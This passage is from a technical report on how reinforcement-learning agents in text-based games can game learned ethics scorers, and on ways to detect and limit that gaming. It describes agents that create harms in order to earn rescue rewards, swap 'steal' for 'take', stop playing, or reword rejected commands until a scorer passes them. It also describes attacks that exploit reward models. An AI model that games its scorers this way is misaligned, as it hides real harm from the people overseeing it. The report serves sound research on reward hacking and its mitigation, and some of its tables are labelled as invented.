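In a more troubling version, the agent creates the need for its own good deeds. If the scorer deducts 0.5 for pushing a guest into the pond and awards 1 for pulling the guest out, the agent gains 0.5 per cycle. Making the penalty for the push larger than the reward for the rescue would stop this, but only if the scorer detects the push. It may well rate "I push guest." more mildly than the act deserves.

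### Hardly playing

The safest way for an agent to avoid penalties is to do nothing that the scorer could rate as harmful. It can walk in circles, look at the scenery or get itself killed. Getting killed can be the best of these if the designer subtracts the scorer's rating directly from the reward, so that even harmless commands bring a small penalty. At 0.2 points per command, the penalties for a long episode have a discounted total of 2 points. If the penalty for dying is only 1 point and the agent has found no other way to earn points, it gets a higher return by dying early.

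The reward-shaped GALAD agent does not seem to have avoided penalties by holding back. The penalty reduced its progress, but an agent that held back should also have done less harm, and this one did more. In ten of the 25 games it did more harm and made less progress. Harm and progress both fell in only seven games, and in some of those the change was tiny.

Of the seven games, *Moonmist* is the clearest candidate for this kind of gaming. Completion halved from 10.85% to 5.46%, and harm fell from 1.68 to 1.34. In *Zork II*, the agent lost two thirds of its progress, but harm fell only from 1.60 to 1.49. These results are more consistent with the penalty confusing the agent than with the agent learning to avoid harmful situations, which is roughly how Ammanabrolu and colleagues explain them.

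The rise in harm could also mean that the agent gamed the scorer in another way, by learning to avoid what the smaller version of Delphi penalised and switching to harms that it missed. The penalties during training would settle this. If the average penalty fell while labelled harm rose, the agent was probably gaming the scorer, but if the penalty stayed high, the agent had failed to learn to avoid it. The published results include only harm and completion, not the penalties.

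### What optimisation does to learned reward models

Researchers have measured similar gaming in the training of language models. Developers train a *reward model* on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its ratings to improve the language model that writes the answers. The reward model scores the quality of text, and it can be gamed just as an ethics scorer can. This is an example of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

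The standard experiment is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so Gao et al. used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its ratings the gold score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels, and then optimised answers against the smaller models while tracking the gold score.

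They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the small model rates highest. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, although the small model's rating kept rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (A − B × d)

Here d measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A is how fast the gold score improves at first, and B is how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. The score peaks at d = A / 2B and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning has the logarithm of d in place of the second d, so it bends down more slowly.

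The formula for best-of-n also gives a rough idea of how strongly a game agent optimises for the scorer's reward. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 10 for the 60,000 answers that Gao and colleagues used at most. An agent that always took the highest-scoring of 30 candidate actions would reach about 2.4, which is mild optimisation for one choice. But the agent makes up to 100 choices in an episode, and their divergences add up.

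Gao and colleagues interpret their curves with an existing list of four ways in which Goodhart's law can operate, and each has a counterpart in games:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Possible case in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selection favours lucky errors in the ratings | The best-rated of 30 commands owes part of its rating to noise |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches cases unlike the training examples | A scorer trained on everyday life rates a spell that turns a guard to stone |
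| Causal | The measure uses a feature that accompanies quality without causing it | Polite verbs usually describe good conduct, so the agent takes the egg politely |
| Adversarial | The agent deliberately manipulates the measure | A capable agent works out which words the scorer flags |

In the regressional kind, when the true quality and the noise both follow bell curves, the share of an apparent advantage that is real equals the variance of the true quality divided by the total variance. If the two variances are equal, an action that seems 2 points better than average is really 1 point better on average. This kind of selection never makes the true score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal cases. They expected no adversarial behaviour from their models, which were too weak for it, and warned that their curves might not hold for models strong enough to behave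 that way.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same problem in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The same form of curve fitted these methods well. Models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. A small game agent may also rely on simple features, such as the verb in a command, and would then learn early to replace "steal" with "take".

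### How far more training data helps

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the most thorough recent study, examines how much optimisation a reward model can withstand for a given amount of training data. A model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score it could deliver.

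That peak grew very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward models, so the exact form is uncertain, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. The pattern held when the researchers added realistic noise that reversed a third of the labels.

Their theory explains why. It puts a ceiling on the true gain from optimising any scorer:

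σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence that the designer allows, σ is how much the true quality of answers varies, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. In effect, p measures how relevant the training data are to that prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling and may only exploit errors. With p at 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data by 37%.

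Relevance may matter more than quantity for game scorers. With 10,000 comparisons, about the size of a modest training set, the data-dependent part of the ceiling drops by 45% if p falls from 1 to 0.001. A scorer trained on everyday dilemmas and used in a dungeon is plausibly in that position. However, the theory assumes that the true qualities of different answers are unrelated, which isn't so for moral judgements, since learning that stealing a purse is wrong also teaches something about stealing a lamp.

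The general finding on reward models, that a learned measure trained on limited examples becomes less reliable when something optimises against it, applies to game scorers too, but the specific figures don't. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whereas the comic classifier learned to sort its own strip's sentences with about 90% accuracy from fewer than 1,400. Aouad and colleagues selected among answers from a fixed model and trained no agent. In both the Gao and Aouad studies, the gold score came from another model, so any error that the two models shared would not have shown up. These experiments also maximised the scorer's rating alone, whereas a game agent maximises points and is affected by the scorer only where the two conflict.

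### Moral classifiers and language-model judges

The closest thing to an adversarial test of moral classifiers is the hard test set of ETHICS, which was built from other models' errors. RoBERTa was wrong nearly four times as often on it as on the ordinary commonsense test. This shows how much a moral scorer's error rate can rise when examples are selected because similar models got them wrong. The dataset's creators had the correct labels and could select for errors directly, whereas a game agent selects for points and finds errors only incidentally.

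A language-model judge that reads the whole scene would probably recognise "take egg" as theft, which would block the easiest way to game the scorer. But if the judge also reads what the agent writes, the agent may be able to persuade it. A two-word command is too short to do this, but prompted agents often write out their reasoning before they act. A model that is rewarded for its moral reasoning, like those in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, can improve its rating by writing better reasons for the same move. It is unclear whether judges of game actions could be fooled this way, and results from a 2022 classifier would be weak evidence about a judge from late 2026.

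### Whether weak agents game scorers at all

The agents in the published Infocom experiments probably gamed the scorer little, if at all. An agent learns to prefer a harm that the scorer misses, such as a theft, only if it finds the harm, earns points from it and connects the two. These agents seldom earned points from anything, and they completed less than 4% of the games on average.

The size of the improvement also suggests that the agent did little or no gaming. On a rough estimate, the commonsense scorer catches about a third of harmful commands. If policy shaping had banned that third and the agent had otherwise behaved as before, the violation score would have fallen by about a third. Gaming would have made the fall smaller, because new harms would have replaced some of the banned ones. The score fell by 39%, slightly more than expected without gaming, but this figure and the estimate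 are both too uncertain to rule out a small amount of gaming.

A weak agent may still be able to game the scorer, because avoiding penalties takes much less skill than winning. Points in these games are rare, but the agent is penalised immediately every time it types a flagged command. The agent with a scorer's penalty in its reward did less harm than plain CALM, so it had evidently learned something from those penalties. Learning to avoid "steal" while still using "take" is no harder. Gao and colleagues also found that a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over-optimised about as much as one with 6 billion. That comparison covers only two sizes, both far larger than a DRRN, but it doesn't support the idea that weaker agents game a scorer less.

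Some ways of gaming the scorer take more ability than others. A weak agent could plausibly switch to a synonym or stop playing. Poisoning a count through four steps that each look innocent, or leading a child towards a bear, takes planning that the agents of 2021 and 2022 didn't show.

Prompted language models can plan that far, and they can search without any training. Suppose a designer puts a scorer between such a model and the game, and the scorer rejects "steal egg". The rejection appears in the model's history, and the model can reword the command on its next turn. If the scorer misses 10% of wordings independently, five attempts give the model a 41% chance of getting at least one through within a single episode. The published TextQuests runs had no scorer in the loop, so nobody knows how often a model would keep trying.

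## Detecting and limiting gaming

A test for gaming has to track both the scorer's ratings and the harm the agent actually does. The labelled games make this possible because a tester can compare the scorer's rating of every action with the reference label.

### A test in four steps

The tester logs every action the agent takes, with the scorer's rating, whether the rating exceeded τ, and the reference label. The tester also trains a control agent on points alone for the same number of steps. The scorer rates the control's actions too, but those ratings don't affect the control. At regular checkpoints, the tester averages the counts of flagged actions and labelled harms over perhaps 50 episodes and plots them, then looks for a point after which flagged actions keep falling while labelled harms level off or rise.

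These invented figures are averages per episode for an agent with a scorer's penalty in its reward:

| Training steps | Flagged actions | Labelled harms | Flagged harms | Missed harms | Missed harms, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5,000 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 15,000 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

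The agent really improves over the first 5,000 steps, and even the harms that the scorer misses become rarer. Over the next 5,000 steps, flagged actions fall by almost half, but labelled harms barely change. From then to the end of the run, flagged actions halve again, while labelled harms rise by nearly a quarter. Someone who watched only the scorer would report an 83% improvement over the whole run, although labelled harms fell by only 16%.

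The share of harms that the scorer misses is a poor warning sign of gaming. It rises from 60% to 67% in the first interval, while the agent is improving, because the penalised harms disappear fastest. The number of misses is more useful, but only when compared with the control's. A more skilful agent meets more people it can rob, so its misses can rise without any gaming. The steered agent ends with 0.8 more misses per episode than the control. If harms were scattered at random over 50 episodes, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.4, and separate training runs probably vary more than that. The tester should repeat the training several times before drawing a conclusion.

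*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes language models that learned school mathematics from other models' ratings of their answers, without seeing the correct answers. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the ratings kept rising.

Under policy shaping, the number of flagged actions is uninformative because a large penalty stops the agent from taking them almost from the start. The tester can still compare how many harmful actions the scorer misses for the trained agent and for the control. It also helps to apply the penalty to the finished control agent without further training. Any extra misses then come from having to pick a different command, and any the trained agent adds beyond those come from learning. If a scorer can veto a prompted language model's commands, the log should include each rejected command and the next few attempts,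 to show how often the model rewords a rejected theft until it passes.

### Checks beyond the first scorer

A new game has no reference labels, but a second scorer can partly replace them if it plays no role in training or in choosing a checkpoint. A growing gap between the two scorers' ratings of the agent's actions is a warning sign of gaming.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such gaps reveal by comparing two reward models that differed only in their random seed. The correlation between their disagreement and answer quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on answers written to exploit one of the models. A large gap between two ethics scorers would therefore deserve attention, but a small one would mean little. The scorers should also have learned from different examples. Delphi would be a weak check on the commonsense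 scorer because both learned from ETHICS.

People should also read samples of play, mostly from actions that the scorer passed. They need the preceding turns, since a poisoning spread over four commands looks harmless when each is read alone. If readers find no harm in 300 randomly chosen unflagged actions, the rate of missed harm is probably below 1%. That still allows about one missed harm in an episode of 100 actions. A separate sample of actions that earned points would focus the review where gaming is rewarded.

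For a paraphrase test, the tester lists the commands the agent uses most, writes other wordings that the game accepts, and runs them all through the scorer. A score gap like the one between "take egg" and "steal egg" doesn't prove that the agent exploits it, because most players type "take" anyway. It would be better evidence if the steered agent used the low-rated wording more often than the control does.

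Testing a scorer on only a handful of paraphrases can make it look more reliable than it is. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) searched for up to 512 rounds per answer for edits that raised a bad answer's rating above a good one's. They found that smaller searches made models look more robust than they were.

How the tester groups the results also matters. *HARVE* (2026) introduces a test of 1,203 matched pairs, each with a sound answer and one that exploits a reward model, covering 13 kinds of exploit. The eight reward models tested failed severely on particular kinds. A similar test for games could pair openly worded thefts with disguised ones and report each type of harm separately.

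Reports should also give results for each game separately, alongside those of a random agent. In the tables that Hendrycks and colleagues published, the policy-shaped agent with the commonsense scorer did less harm than the random agent in 20 of the 25 games, the same in one and more in four. On average it did 31% less harm and made four times as much progress, so its lower harm wasn't just a result of playing badly. In *Starcross*, though, neither agent earned any points, so the shaped agent's lower violation score (1.47 against 4.34) is less reassuring. An agent that types "wait" every turn would be a better comparison in that game, because a low violation score is no evidence of good judgement if the shaped agent gets no further than an inactive one. The published tables don't include such an agent.

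### Why tuning uses up the labels

The reference labels become a less independent test each time a designer uses them to choose w, τ or a stopping point. Suppose ten settings all have a true violation score of 2.0, and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest of the ten measurements will average about 1.54, so a designer who picks that setting will report a 23% improvement that doesn't exist. Repeated tuning also favours agents whose harms are unlabelled, much as training favours harms that the scorer misses.

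Hendrycks and colleagues recommend limiting such tuning to *Zork I*, *Enchanter*, *Stationfall*, *Suspect* and *Sherlock*, which leaves 20 games for testing. The five are two fantasy adventures, a science fiction comedy and two mysteries, and they are fairly typical of the whole set. The CALM agent's violation score averages 2.87 in them and 3.13 in all 25 games, or 1.82 and 1.90 with policy shaping. But CALM's score ranges from 0.79 in *Enchanter* to 5.62 in *Suspect*, so one or two games can largely determine which setting is chosen.

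### Giving the scorer more to read

Researchers have tried only a few ways to keep agents in text-based games from gaming the scorer. The simplest is to give the scorer the scene and the game's reply as well as the command.

The main drawback of judging outcomes before acting is the extra computation. The agent would have to try each of its 30 candidate actions in a saved copy of the game, and the scorer would have to rate all 30 replies. A penalty in the reward requires only one rating, after the action.

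Ammanabrolu et al. and Mujtaba et al. both used scorers that read the scene, but neither compared the same scorer with and without the scene text, so their results don't show how much gaming that text prevents.

### Retraining on the agent's own play

A designer can have people label the harms the scorer missed, retrain the scorer on those labels, and repeat as the agent changes. HuMAL, an agent by Shi and colleagues that learns one person's values, uses a similar method. *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents* (Shi, 2025) gives a full account.

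HuMAL starts with CALM and the commonsense scorer. As it plays, it saves the transcripts that earned the most points in the fewest steps. At intervals, the scorer selects the moments it rates as morally significant, and a person rates each action from −3 (very bad) to 3 (very good). HuMAL converts these ratings to good-or-bad labels to retrain the scorer. It also uses the ratings to retrain the model that proposes commands, giving less weight to badly rated actions. An action rated −1 gets two thirds of the normal weight, and one rated −3 gets none.

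In the main experiment, which covered ten games, the reference labels took the place of the person:

| Agent | Violation score | Percent completion |
|---|---|---|
| Policy shaping, original scorer | 1.75 | 6.10 |
| HuMAL with reward shaping | 1.30 | 6.63 |
| HuMAL with policy shaping | 1.01 | 6.75 |
| The same, scorer not retrained | 1.63 | 7.03 |
| The same, command model not retrained | 0.98 | 5.90 |
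| Policy shaping with an oracle | 0.20 | 5.97 |

The violation score fell by 42%, from 1.75 to 1.01. The thesis reports 73%, apparently because it divides by the smaller number. Even 42% may overstate the method's effect. The figures in the first row match the 2021 results game by game, so they probably come from agents that trained for 15,000 steps, while HuMAL trained for 40,000. A fairer comparison is with the version of HuMAL whose scorer stayed fixed, which gives a reduction of 38%. Retraining the scorer produced nearly all the drop in harm, while retraining the command model mainly helped the agent get further in the games.

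MorAL, an earlier agent in the same thesis, also learns from its own best transcripts but gets no human feedback. In the eight games used in both experiments, MorAL's violation score averages 2.03, hardly better than ordinary policy shaping at 2.06, while HuMAL's averages 1.19. The two agents made similar progress, so the human labels probably account for more of HuMAL's gain than the extra practice does.

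HuMAL evaluates its agent with the same labels that trained its scorer, in the same games. The result is therefore good evidence that a scorer can adapt to a game once somebody labels part of it, but much weaker evidence that the agent would behave well in an unlabelled game. HuMAL is also a flawed defence against gaming because the scorer selects which moments people review. If it rates a theft as harmless, people may never see the theft and correct the rating. Also showing them a random sample of the moments the scorer passed over would fix this with little extra effort.

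Shi also ran a trial in which four people each trained an agent on *Zork I*. They gave an average of 1,048 ratings each over 17 rounds, which at ten seconds per rating is about three hours' work for one game. Each agent completed nearly 10% of the game. Each person then judged all four agents. On average, people gave their own agent an immorality score of 1.07, while the other participants gave it 1.88. Shi takes this as evidence that the agents learned their trainers' personal values. The difference could also arise if people knew which agent was theirs and judged it more kindly.

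### Several scorers instead of one

Combining scorers into an *ensemble* helps when they make different mistakes. Suppose two scorers make errors independently, and the designer blocks any command that either one flags. If each misses 10% of harms, only 1% of harms get through. But if each also wrongly flags 10% of harmless commands, together they block 19% of harmless commands.

Averaging avoids this rise in false alarms but leaves shared errors in place. If each of K scorers has error variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between any two scorers' errors, the variance of the average is

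σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / K)

With ρ at 0.5, four scorers reduce the variance by 37.5%, and no number of scorers can reduce it by more than half. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles reduce gaming if their members have no systematic bias, but warns that models fine-tuned from the same base model may share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that earlier experiments found such shared errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately performed better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, though every member still shared some failures.

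Using models from different developers doesn't fully prevent gaming either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* describes a test that averaged the verdicts of four models, including the one in training. The combined rating rose more smoothly than a single model's, but accuracy still fell eventually. The ensemble was fairly strict, because it averaged the logarithms of probabilities, which gives low ratings extra weight.

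None of the main experiments on the Infocom games or MACHIAVELLI tested an ensemble of ethics scorers. An ensemble would be easy to try, since RoBERTa, ModernBERT and Delphi's base model were pretrained separately and each extra scorer adds only one rating per command.

### Training the scorer against an attacker

In adversarial training, a designer searches for the scorer's mistakes and adds them to its training examples. Bukharin and colleagues did this for reward models by training a language model as the attacker. They rewarded the attacker for answers that the target model rated highly and a second reward model rated very low. In human checks, 79% to 100% of its attacks on three leading reward models succeeded. One model gave high ratings to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

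They then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data as bad examples and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacker no longer succeeded. In the tests on real preference data, a language model trained on the new ratings kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained on ordinary ratings. The process took 672 GPU hours, three times the usual amount. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

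Tamber and colleagues compared several kinds of adversarial training on a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, with the average number of edits in brackets:

| Extra training | Character and word edits | Plausible word swaps | Unrelated sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
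| Character and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% (276) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Paraphrase training taught the model to give similar ratings to answers with the same meaning. It helped very little, though it seems the obvious fix for a scorer that rates "take" and "steal" differently. Attacks that swapped in plausible words nearly always succeeded, even against the combined training. But those attacks needed dozens of edits to a long answer, and a two-word command is too short for that. Paraphrase training might work better on game commands, where a designer could list most of the accepted verbs.

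Two other methods do not retrain the reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to exploit a fixed reward model and another to recognise exploitation from the reward model's internal activity. A detector trained on one kind of task helped suppress exploits in others. *HARVE* edits the reward model's last layer to remove its sensitivity to features that distinguish exploits from sound answers. This needs only a small set of matched examples, and on eight reward models it worked better than fine-tuning. Editing an ethics scorer this way risks removing a useful signal, because polite wording can disguise a theft but usually accompanies good conduct.

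None of the main studies tests these methods with an ethics scorer in a text-based game. An attacker for such a scorer would be simple to build, since it only has to find commands that trigger a harmful label but get a low wrongness rating. Using a game's labels this way would make that game unsuitable for the final test.

### Limiting the agent's training

Developers of language models often subtract a penalty when the model in training drifts from a reference model. For a game agent, the reward would become

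r′ − β × log(π(a) / π₀(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, π₀(a) is the reference agent's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence between π and π₀. The penalty keeps the agent near behaviour on which the scorer has been tested, but it also preserves the reference agent's faults. The plain agent in the egg example steals 75% of the time, so using it as the reference with a large β would preserve the habit that the scorer is meant to change. A model of careful human play would be a better reference.

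Limiting drift can also hold back real improvement. Tamber and colleagues trained a language model on ordinary ratings with two values of β, which sets the strength of the limit, and had another model compare its answers with the untrained model's. At the lower value, the trained model won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 39.2%. With β doubled, it won 52.5% and lost 40.3%. Training on more robust ratings gave better results at both values, so a better reward model still helped with the drift limit in place.

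Early stopping takes even fewer resources. The designer keeps the checkpoint with the best independent results, which in the invented run is at 10,000 steps, with 3.4 labelled harms instead of 4.2. Timing matters a good deal, since in one of the set-ups used by Bukharin and colleagues, ordinary training gave its best results after only 50 steps. Hendrycks and colleagues stopped some game agents early in training, but only those that had earned no points after 5,000 steps. That rule saves computation but does nothing about gaming.

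Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest combining reward shaping with policy shaping. This should reduce gaming if the two parts have different information. A scorer that reads commands could block "steal egg" immediately, and another that reads the game's reply could penalise the theft however the command was worded. If the command scorer did both jobs, it would miss "take egg" both times. The designer would have to tune two weights and handle false alarms from both scorers. Shi tested HuMAL with each kind of shaping separately, and Mujtaba and colleagues combined two forms of policy shaping, so neither experiment tested this proposal.

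### Errors that every check shares

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker misses any bad answer that all the reward models rate highly. Comparing scorers with each other, or with labels, likewise fails to reveal a harm that both miss, such as leaving a guest to drown.

Human readers can find some of the harms that the labels miss, and the overlap between the readers' findings and the labels gives a rough estimate of how many harms both miss. Suppose readers find 40 harms in a set of transcripts, the labels mark 50, and 32 appear on both lists. The labels then cover 80% of what the readers found. If the two lists are independent, the labels also cover about 80% of all the harms, so the true total is about 62 or 63. The two lists together contain 58 different harms, so four or five are probably on neither.

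The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the readers and annotators work independently. Readers who work from the annotators' list of examples will tend to overlook what the annotators overlooked, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Readers should therefore judge the transcripts before they see that list.
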